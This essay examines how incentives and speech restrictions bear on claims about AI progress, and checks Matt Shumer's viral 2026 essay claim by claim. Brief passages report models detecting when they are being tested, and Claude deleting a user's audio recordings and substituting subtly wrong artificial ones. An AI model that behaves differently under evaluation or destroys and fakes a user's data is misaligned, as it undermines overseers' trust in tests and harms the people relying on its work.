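Ten founders raising money from the same excited investors have the same reason to make the same claim, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten independent witnesses. If they were independent and each claim had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 58, enough to raise a 50% probability to 98%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the investment climate makes all ten founders announce the claim whether or not it is true. Otherwise each independently gives an honest opinion, with the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 used above. All ten would then make the claim with probability 0.55 if it were true and 0.50 if it were false. The ratio is about 1.1, so the listener ends at 53%, lower than after hearing a single founder. Ten honest opinions on a hard question would probably have differed somewhat, so unanimity suggests that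 the investment climate is responsible.

Sources can also depend on one another because they share evidence. Nguyen and Fithian checked METR's statistics using METR's own data, so their agreement is no evidence about whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work.

Agreement between people is stronger evidence when their incentives oppose each other on the claim in question. ControlAI and the AI industry's political fund, for example, have opposing incentives on regulation but not on how fast AI is progressing, so their agreement about speed shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

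### True facts that mislead

Someone who gains from a claim can mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to report. Suppose that a new model is either better than its rival and wins 70% of the tests that compare them, or no better and wins half. The developer announces that it won three. If the developer chose those three tests in advance and ran no others, the probability of three wins is 0.34 if the model is better and 0.125 if it isn't. A reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now think there is a 73% chance that the model is better. If the developer instead ran ten tests and published three that it won, the reader's estimate should rise only to 51%, because the chance of at least three wins in ten is over 99% for the better model and about 95% for the equal one.

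A company can report a test result accurately without mentioning seven other tests it ran. How much the result means depends on those seven, so a reader should ask which other tests the company ran, who chose the ones it published, and whether it would have published an unfavourable result.

The same question applies to critics. In an essay answering predictions by Microsoft's head of AI, Marcus pointed out that a database of court cases in which lawyers relied on material invented by AI had grown from 112 entries to 914 in less than a year. That is good evidence that language models still invent things, but weak evidence on whether they now do so more or less often, because Marcus didn't say how many more lawyers were using them. If use grew more than about eightfold, the error rate fell. More people may also have been looking for and reporting such cases.

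Companies can also limit what insiders say about them. Willison quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's description of an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. While such an agreement is in force, former employees can praise the company but not criticise it, so a lack of critics among them is no sign that they are content.

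Employers restrict current staff too. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* and promised a sequel about 2027 and later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that OpenAI then hired him and limited what he could speculate about in public, and that he did not publish the sequel while he worked there. This rule held back a forecast of very fast progress, so restrictions on speech can hide optimistic claims as well as doubts.

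### Kokotajlo's and Coxon's departures

A statement against interest is stronger evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives up more to make it. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement because, he said, he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. He expected to lose his equity as a result, and estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a little scared of media attention.

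He appears to have kept the equity. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told its former employees in May 2024 that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so. It also said it would release them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual. 80,000 Hours accordingly describes him as having risked, rather than lost, millions of dollars. This matters little for judging his sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

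This kind of evidence becomes weaker if people expect to be rewarded for it. After Kokotajlo's refusal became known, participants in an online discussion suggested raising money to repay part of what he had given up, partly to encourage others to do the same. Kokotajlo told them not to worry about him. But if departing employees could count on repayment, refusing to sign would cost them much less and would be weaker evidence of what they believed. Attention is also a reward, and about a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, although Kokotajlo could hardly have counted on that a year earlier.

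Jacob Coxon gave up unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that his shares would have started to vest after six. Coxon told her that he "no longer" had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Coxon could have said the same things two months later, after his own shares had started to vest.

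He had some financial incentive, because he still held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, which could gain value if investors took his warnings as proof of how powerful AI is becoming. But he also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do. A shareholder trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to propose that.

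Coxon's departure is therefore strong evidence that he meant what he said. He reported hearing people at Anthropic describe the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed that staff really believed AI could kill everyone. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's staff are lying in their public statements, but it isn't evidence against motivated reasoning or a selection effect.

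A sincere author can also be wrong, as Herbert Simon was by thirty years about the chess champion. In the worked example, removing the founder's financial motive leaves her honest opinion, which favoured the claim with probability 0.8 if it was true and 0.2 if it was false. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 4, and the listener ends at 80%. But this assumes that her honest opinion is usually right. An engineer's opinion may well be usually right when she describes a model she used last week. When she predicts what AI will do in several years, her opinion might favour the claim with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The ratio would be only 1.25, and the listener would end at 56% however much she had sacrificed.

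Coxon's remark that models can detect when someone is testing them describes something he had worked with every day. His warning that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already" is a prediction, and the word "could" makes it hard to prove wrong. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, so his fear depends on how quickly future models improve. Losing his equity gave him no special knowledge of that, but three years of training models at two leading companies may have.

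A statement against the speaker's own interest gains the most credibility when it is about something the speaker has seen. That is why Anthropic's admission in September 2026 that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of the company's development speed was more believable than the opposite claim would have been.

### What medicine has measured

For decades, medical researchers have measured how much sponsors' interests slant research by comparing trials that drug companies fund for their own products with other trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pools 75 papers that made such comparisons. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about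 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The usual signs of careless research don't explain the slant. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results less often. A company can run a careful trial and still choose a comparison that favours its product, such as testing its drug against a weak dose of a rival's. An AI company can similarly compare its new model with a competitor's old one.

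A reader can't discount a sponsored trial by dividing by 1.27, because that figure is not a likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials find a benefit with probability 0.7 if a drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. If sponsorship multiplied both probabilities by 1.27, the ratio between them would still be 7, and a favourable sponsored trial would be as informative as a favourable independent one. If the whole increase came from drugs that don't work, the 0.1 would rise to about 0.32 and the ratio would fall to about 2.2. A favourable sponsored trial would then raise the probability that a drug works from 50% to 69%, compared with 88% for an independent trial. The measured figure would be 1.27 in both cases.

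The slant also varies with the subject. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry were favourable, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. The ratio is about 17, but with so few reviews the true figure could be anything from about 2 to 127. Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, gave a different result. Of the studies with industry money, 18 of 19 drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 of the rest. But *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that the studies without industry money measured larger effects, so a reader who automatically marked down the industry's measurements would have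 corrected them in the wrong direction.

Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for claims about AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains why the comparison is possible in medicine. Most trial reports declare who paid for them, so researchers can sort them cleanly by funding. Trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough to combine. There are also many trials to compare, and the 75 papers in the Cochrane review covered more than 8,000.

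Claims about AI meet none of these conditions. Few forecasters publish their shareholdings, their milestones differ too much to average the dates, and few of the deadlines have passed. The nearest equivalent to the medical comparison would be to compare the scores developers announce for their models with the scores outsiders get by running the same tests on the same models. This would measure the slant in benchmark scores but not in predictions about 2030.

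Even in medicine, nobody can look up how much to discount a single study. When the review came out, Professor Bero, one of its authors, said that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases" (Medical Xpress, 2017). The average bias is well established, but it doesn't show which studies are biased.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to disclose the author's stake, as Marcus has asked newspapers to do. Knowing about the stake helps readers judge how strongly the claim counts as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim more accurate. In medicine, sponsored trials remain slanted even though most reports declare their funding.

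Publishing more detail about the research may not help much either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Of the trials funded by industry alone, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The rate was 90% for trials whose full plan was available and 84% for those whose plan was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, only 50 trials had no available plan, and all the trials were among the most cited of their time, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

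Disclosures could usefully cover restrictions on speech as well as money. One participant in the discussion about Kokotajlo proposed that people publicly list the confidentiality agreements they have signed and roughly what each one covers. Readers could then tell whether someone has no criticism or isn't allowed to voice it. This wouldn't work for agreements like OpenAI's old one, which forbade signers to mention it.

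A published track record is more informative than a list of shareholdings because it shows how often the speaker has been right. The record must give probabilities and include the dull predictions, and it takes years to build. Few of the people who forecast AGI have a long one, though the *AI 2027* team includes Eli Lifland, who was ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. The team also includes a venture capitalist, Jonas Vollmer. Lifland's record should carry more weight than Vollmer's profession, since only the record is evidence of accuracy.

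Forecasters who bet lose money when they are wrong, and the odds they accept show how likely they think an outcome is. A person who stakes $1,000 to win $4,000 breaks even if she is right 20% of the time. But the stakes are usually tiny compared with what people gain from their employers. An engineer with $10 million in shares who loses a $10,000 bet recovers the money if the publicity raises the share price by 0.1%. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone also can't collect if she is right. Bets work best when both people would be embarrassed to lose and the question has a clear deadline, as in the bet that Marcus and Miles Brundage will settle at the end of 2027.

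Outside evaluation changes the likelihood ratio most, because a tester with no stake is much less likely than a founder to confirm a false claim, provided the tester is free to publish bad news. If a company hired three of the testers in the worked example separately and released only favourable reports, the chance of at least one appearing would be 0.97 if the claim were true and 0.27 if it were false. The ratio would fall from 7 to about 3.6, and the listener's confidence in the claim would be 78% instead of 88%.

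Testers also come from a small community with many ties to the companies they test. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed people in influential positions who might still be under a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Beth Barnes, then METR's head of research, said OpenAI had recently released her from such a promise. Chris Painter, METR's head of policy, and Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, said they had never signed one. These answers are reassuring about those people, but evaluators should publish their ties with their results so that nobody has to ask.

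Registered forecasts are the best remedy for selected evidence. Before the result is known, the forecaster gives an independent keeper a prediction with its definition, deadline and probability. The keeper later publishes every prediction, including the failures. To register his forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Amodei would have had to specify whose code he meant and how to count it. A company could also register which tests it will run on a new model before running them, so that it couldn't publish only the favorable results. Nobody seems to have tested whether registration or betting makes forecasts about AI more accurate, so the case for both rests on reasoning and on experience in other fields.

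### When the reasons are secret

Some readers will object that incentives deserve more weight when a company keeps its technical reasons secret, and Taylor pointed out that rivalry gives companies a respectable excuse for secrecy. An author's motive hardly matters when anyone can check her reasons for mistakes, but it matters much more when readers have only her word.

The objection is correct, but it supports a smaller conclusion than people often draw from it. Doubting the founder's word moves the likelihood ratio of her claim towards 1. A reader who began at 50% and suspects that she would make the claim regardless 90% of the time should end at 52%. The reader has no reason to drop to 20%, because an interested person's secret argument isn't evidence against her claim. A reader with other evidence, such as METR's measurements or the record of earlier forecasts, can rely on that instead.

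A company's secrecy may also be evidence, depending on what the company would otherwise publish. Most AI companies conceal how they train their models whether or not the methods work, so a refusal to describe a method is little evidence of whether it works. But if a company usually announces its scores on a well-known test and omits them for one model, a poor result is a likely explanation.

Readers can also be too quick to assume that a claim has secret reasons behind it. One participant in the argument over Taylor's essay recalled that the United States justified the Space Shuttle by claiming it would save money, which it obviously wouldn't. Soviet officials assumed the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready, but by this participant's account no such use existed. People make the same mistake when they infer from an AI company's heavy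 spending that it must have seen something extraordinary.

Insiders can share part of their reasoning without giving away methods. Another participant suggested publishing one's full range of dates, saying roughly how much of it depends on private technical arguments, and explaining the rest. Even someone like Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, could do this. Readers could then check the public part and discount only the private part.

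A company can also show its secret evidence to a third party that both it and the public trust, as Anthropic did with METR. Readers still had to take METR's word for the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but METR had less to gain from a high estimate, so readers should give its word more weight than Anthropic's.

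## How well does one viral essay hold up, claim by claim?

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of an AI writing company, tried to explain to his parents what was happening in AI. He turned the explanation into an essay of about 5,000 words, "Something Big Is Happening", and posted it on X. By 12 February it had 73 million views, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), a repost of a magazine interview. The interviewer warned that X's figures aren't always reliable, and one person can account for several views. The essay still reached far more people than most writing about AI, and many of its claims are specific enough to check.

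### What Shumer argued

Shumer asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, the world had changed. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shorter version that Fortune printed, Shumer (2026) wrote that he thought AI had reached the same "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

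His main evidence was his own work. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he wrote. He said he would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product that was "usually perfect". He expected law, finance, medicine, accounting and other office work to go the same way. He also repeated Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. According to a summary titled *Something Big Is Happening*, the full essay also used METR's time horizons and described AI's part in building new AI.

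Shumer thought the debate over whether AI was "hitting a wall" was finished. Before most of his critics had questioned his motives, he wrote that anyone who still believed progress was stalling hadn't used the current models, was relying on an experience from 2024, or had "an incentive to downplay what's happening".

### Shumer's company, his investments and Reflection 70B

Shumer co-founded OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) reports that he was also backing the start-ups Etched and AgentRelay. He disclosed to his readers that he built and invested in AI companies. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reports that Tim Rice of the Daily Wire mocked him as a seller of AI tools who tells people that their only way out is to pay for "AI tools like his". That was a little unfair, since the $20-a-month subscriptions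 Shumer recommended were for Claude and ChatGPT. But he also invited readers to follow his account for reviews of new models, and his businesses gain when more people adopt AI.

One of Shumer's earlier claims was a better reason for caution. On 5 September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, an adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.1 that was supposed to notice and correct its own mistakes before answering. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* quotes him calling it "the world's top open-source model" and saying that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. Independent testers could not reproduce his scores. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis found the model did worse than the Llama model it was based on. A private version did better, but Artificial Analysis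 couldn't confirm which model it was testing. Users also found signs that the online service sometimes passed their requests to Anthropic's Claude.

One user on X accused Shumer of "fraud in the AI research community". Shumer did not directly answer the accusation, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024). At the launch he had praised Glaive, the start-up that supplied the training data, without mentioning that he had invested in it. He replied that he had disclosed the investment before.

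Shumer apologised on 10 September and said he had got ahead of himself. Summiz's *Final Reflection 70B Update* summarises his fuller, later explanation. He had left the training to Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, and had no direct access to the process or the finished model. He relied on Chaudhary's reports and did not check the scores properly before the launch, which he had timed partly to beat rival models. When he later trained the model himself from Chaudhary's data and code, it scored far below the figures he had announced.

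Chaudhary blamed a bug in the testing code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists his corrected scores. Four were lower than the originals and two were slightly higher. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the score fell from 99.2% to 95.2%, which means about six times as many wrong answers. He denied that the service had ever used Claude, and said Shumer had no access to its code or servers. Several researchers still didn't believe Chaudhary. The tests showed that the announced scores were wrong, but couldn't show whether Shumer had known.

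Under the rule for discounting claims from people with a stake in them, this history is a reason to give little weight to Shumer's word about how well a system works. It has no bearing on what other people had measured or could try for themselves.

### Eight claims

Several of Shumer's claims combine a fact with an exaggeration, so the table separates the two.

| Claim in the essay | Verdict by late 2026 |
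|---|---|
| Coding agents can do long jobs alone | Supported |
| Their work is "usually perfect" and needs no corrections | Overstated |
| What half works today will work almost perfectly in six months | Overstated |
| METR's time horizons will reach days within a year | Supported |
| AI will therefore work independently for days | Overstated |
| AI helps to build its successors | Supported |
| AI will build its successors on its own in one to two years | Not yet decidable |
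| Half of entry-level office jobs will go in one to five years | Not yet decidable |

### Coding agents

Other programmers had noticed the same change. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dated it to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. He quoted Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades and wrote his last code by hand late that year. Simon Willison described a post by Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, who started with a simple tool for collecting YouTube data and gave the agents increasingly hard projects. Karpathy had reversed his opinion in December. Shumer noticed a little later than they did, writing that "something clicked" only with the releases of GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026.

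In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that Shumer had no data showing that agents could write whole apps without errors. Marcus agreed that something had changed and that people could leave the newest systems to work alone for longer. But a skilled programmer he knew said that the tools were right only "sometimes", and that this made them more dangerous because people stop checking. Marcus also cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had asked an English teacher for permission to use recordings of the sounds of English in an app. Claude deleted all the recordings and replaced them with artificial ones that were subtly wrong.

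Marcus also complained that Shumer had left out a METR experiment. According to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel, developers in the experiment took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to take 24% less time. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The experiment is better evidence that programmers misjudge how much AI helps them. That weakens Shumer's account of his own week and a later METR survey, in which 349 technical workers typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR itself doubted that the effect was so large.

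Tests since February have confirmed that agents can do very long jobs. In April METR reported that they could finish some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reached a similar conclusion for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. But Shumer's "no corrections needed" was an exaggeration. Many jobs aren't easy to check, and OpenAI's agents, with much newer models than he had, still failed more than half the time on research tasks of two to four hours.

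Shumer's prediction about the pace of improvement has failed more clearly than any of his others. He told readers that if AI could even "kind of" do something, they could be "almost certain that in six months it'll do it near perfectly". Those six months ended in August, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed on about two thirds of tasks of four to eight hours, though they were much better than in March.

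### METR's time horizons

According to the summary of the full essay, Shumer wrote that AI could complete tasks of roughly ten minutes a year earlier and of nearly five hours by November 2025. The five-hour figure was METR's estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) also quotes. The ten-minute figure was too low, because METR's table gives an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Starting from an hour, the horizon had grown about fivefold, but Shumer's figures make the growth look almost thirtyfold. Marcus did not mention this error.

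Shumer's forecast was more careful than his account of past progress. He wrote that AI would work independently for days within a year, weeks within two and a month within three. Starting at 4 hours 50 minutes and doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours after one year, 52 after two and 171 after three, so he was using the slower of the two rates he mentioned. METR's measurements reached 16 hours in March, a month after he wrote, and about a working week by November.

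METR's new, longer tasks have made it less likely that the apparent jump in capability with Opus 4.6 was a statistical artifact. It was reasonable to doubt the acceleration in the spring, when Understanding AI raised this possibility. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's tests, so nobody could say how much better it was than earlier models.

Marcus objected mainly that Shumer mentioned neither the 50% success rate behind the numbers nor that METR's tasks are about software. Rajat made the same point about the 50% rate in *Something big is being sold*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds other differences from real work that METR itself had listed. METR's tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few limit resources such as money, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes.

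These objections have held up well. Time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate, and OpenAI's horizon on its own research work was still only about 16 minutes in October. Someone who left an agent to work alone for two days because of METR's chart would probably be disappointed.

### AI that builds its successor

In *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer quoted OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3 Codex, which called the model "instrumental in creating itself". Early versions had helped to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This is useful support work, but "creating itself" suggests much more. In February, readers also had no evidence for the claim beyond OpenAI's own account, so it is odd that Marcus did not challenge it.

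The evidence that AI helps build its successors is stronger now, and by November it was clearly doing so. That month METR attributed most of the speedup in Anthropic's development to AI, though it was very unsure of the share.

Shumer's other claim, which he took from Amodei, was that AI might be only one to two years from building the next generation on its own, or between February 2027 and February 2028. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, did not expect this in 2026 but thought a model might train its successor from start to finish "within a year or two", certainly as a demonstration with a model that is not among the most advanced. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, so his agreement is not independent support, although he called his view reluctant.

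Two findings from late 2026 suggest a longer wait. OpenAI's specialists said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people, and METR's researchers scored AI-designed tests and considered none of them useful. Both findings concern deciding what to do next, which an AI working without people would have to do itself. Neither rules out a successful demonstration in 2027.

### Office work and the date for job losses

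Shumer expected other office work to follow programming after a short delay. In the interview he guessed, as an illustration, that a model at "level 50" in writing code might be at level 20 in law, and that the next one would be at 100 and 50. METR's comparison of different kinds of work partly supports him. Time horizons grew at similar rates in each, but tasks on a computer screen were about two years behind software, even assuming the faster rate of growth.

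Business AI's *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* has the most detailed argument against assuming that AI's progress in programming will carry over to all other work. Agents can test their own code, but reviewing a contract requires knowing what the client is trying to achieve, and a financial model is only as good as its assumptions. Even when AI can do a job, somebody has to accept liability for the result, retrain staff and persuade clients, and benchmarks don't measure these obstacles.

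Nobody can yet say whether Amodei's forecast about jobs was right. The forecast period runs from February 2027 to February 2031, counted from the essay. Other chief executives had disagreed with him at Davos, as Rajat noted, but Shumer reported only that many people in the industry thought the forecast conservative. Those people mostly share the same interests, so the number who agree adds little evidence.

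The forecast is specific enough to check partway through. Losing half of entry-level jobs over five years at a steady rate means losing about 13% each year, or about a quarter by February 2028. Checking this would still require defining which jobs count as entry-level and estimating how many there would have been without AI. If most of the losses come in the last year, a check in 2028 will miss them.

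Shumer was more cautious in interviews than in his essay. He told TBPN that the effect would depend on how quickly firms deploy AI and on a person's role, with junior lawyers at risk sooner than partners, according to TBPN Digest. In the magazine interview he said of his readers that it "may not affect them in a year", which is hard to reconcile with the essay's comparison to February 2020.

### What the interests would have told a reader

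A reader who rejected the whole essay because Shumer sells AI would have been wrong about coding agents, the growth of METR's time horizons and AI's help in AI research. Abram Brown, in The Information, thought the essay lacked credibility because Shumer had a concentrated economic interest in the technology, but still agreed with him that AI had reached an inflection point.

A reader who dismissed the critics because Marcus writes a newsletter for people who doubt AI companies would have believed that agents' work is usually perfect, and would have missed the 50% success rate, which anyone can confirm in METR's description of its method. Marcus's admission that the newest agents had improved was also stronger evidence than praise from an investor, because it went against the position he is known for.

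Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work with the Abundance Institute, had a different stake. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (2026), they called the essay irresponsible partly because fear puts legislators under pressure to restrict AI. They wanted laws protecting a "right to compute". They agreed with Shumer about what AI can do, as one would expect of people who want it to spread. Their complaint about his tone may be fair, but it isn't evidence about the pace of progress.

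Shumer's record was a better guide to the essay's accuracy than his shareholdings. The claims that relied on his own judgement of how well AI works, or soon would, were exaggerated, as similar claims of his had been in 2024. The claims that held up better had support from METR or other programmers.

### Readers who found it useful

Some readers thought the essay was useful despite its faults. Shumer had said that most writing on the subject was too technical for his parents. Paul Roetzer, whose company earns money teaching businesses about AI, agreed that outsiders knew far too little, and said he kept meeting business users who judged the technology by the free version of ChatGPT. In SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million*, he called it "the right essay at the right time", though he expected resistance to change to slow adoption.

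The columnist Megan McArdle defended the essay in a more unusual way. Critics had sneered that AI wrote it, and she replied that if "AI-generated word salad" could persuade so many people, they should expect AI to be more disruptive. But Shumer had done much of the work himself, giving the AI examples of articles he admired, explaining where he disagreed, and spending more than an hour answering its first round of questions. The episode shows that AI can help a writer reach a very large audience, but not that it can replace an accountant.

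Business AI rated Shumer's advice the most valuable part of the essay and said a reader could follow it without accepting his dates. He recommended spending an hour a day trying AI on real work, and saving more money in case his forecast was right. An accountant who tries AI this way will learn how often it fails on her own clients' returns, which neither Shumer nor Marcus could tell her.
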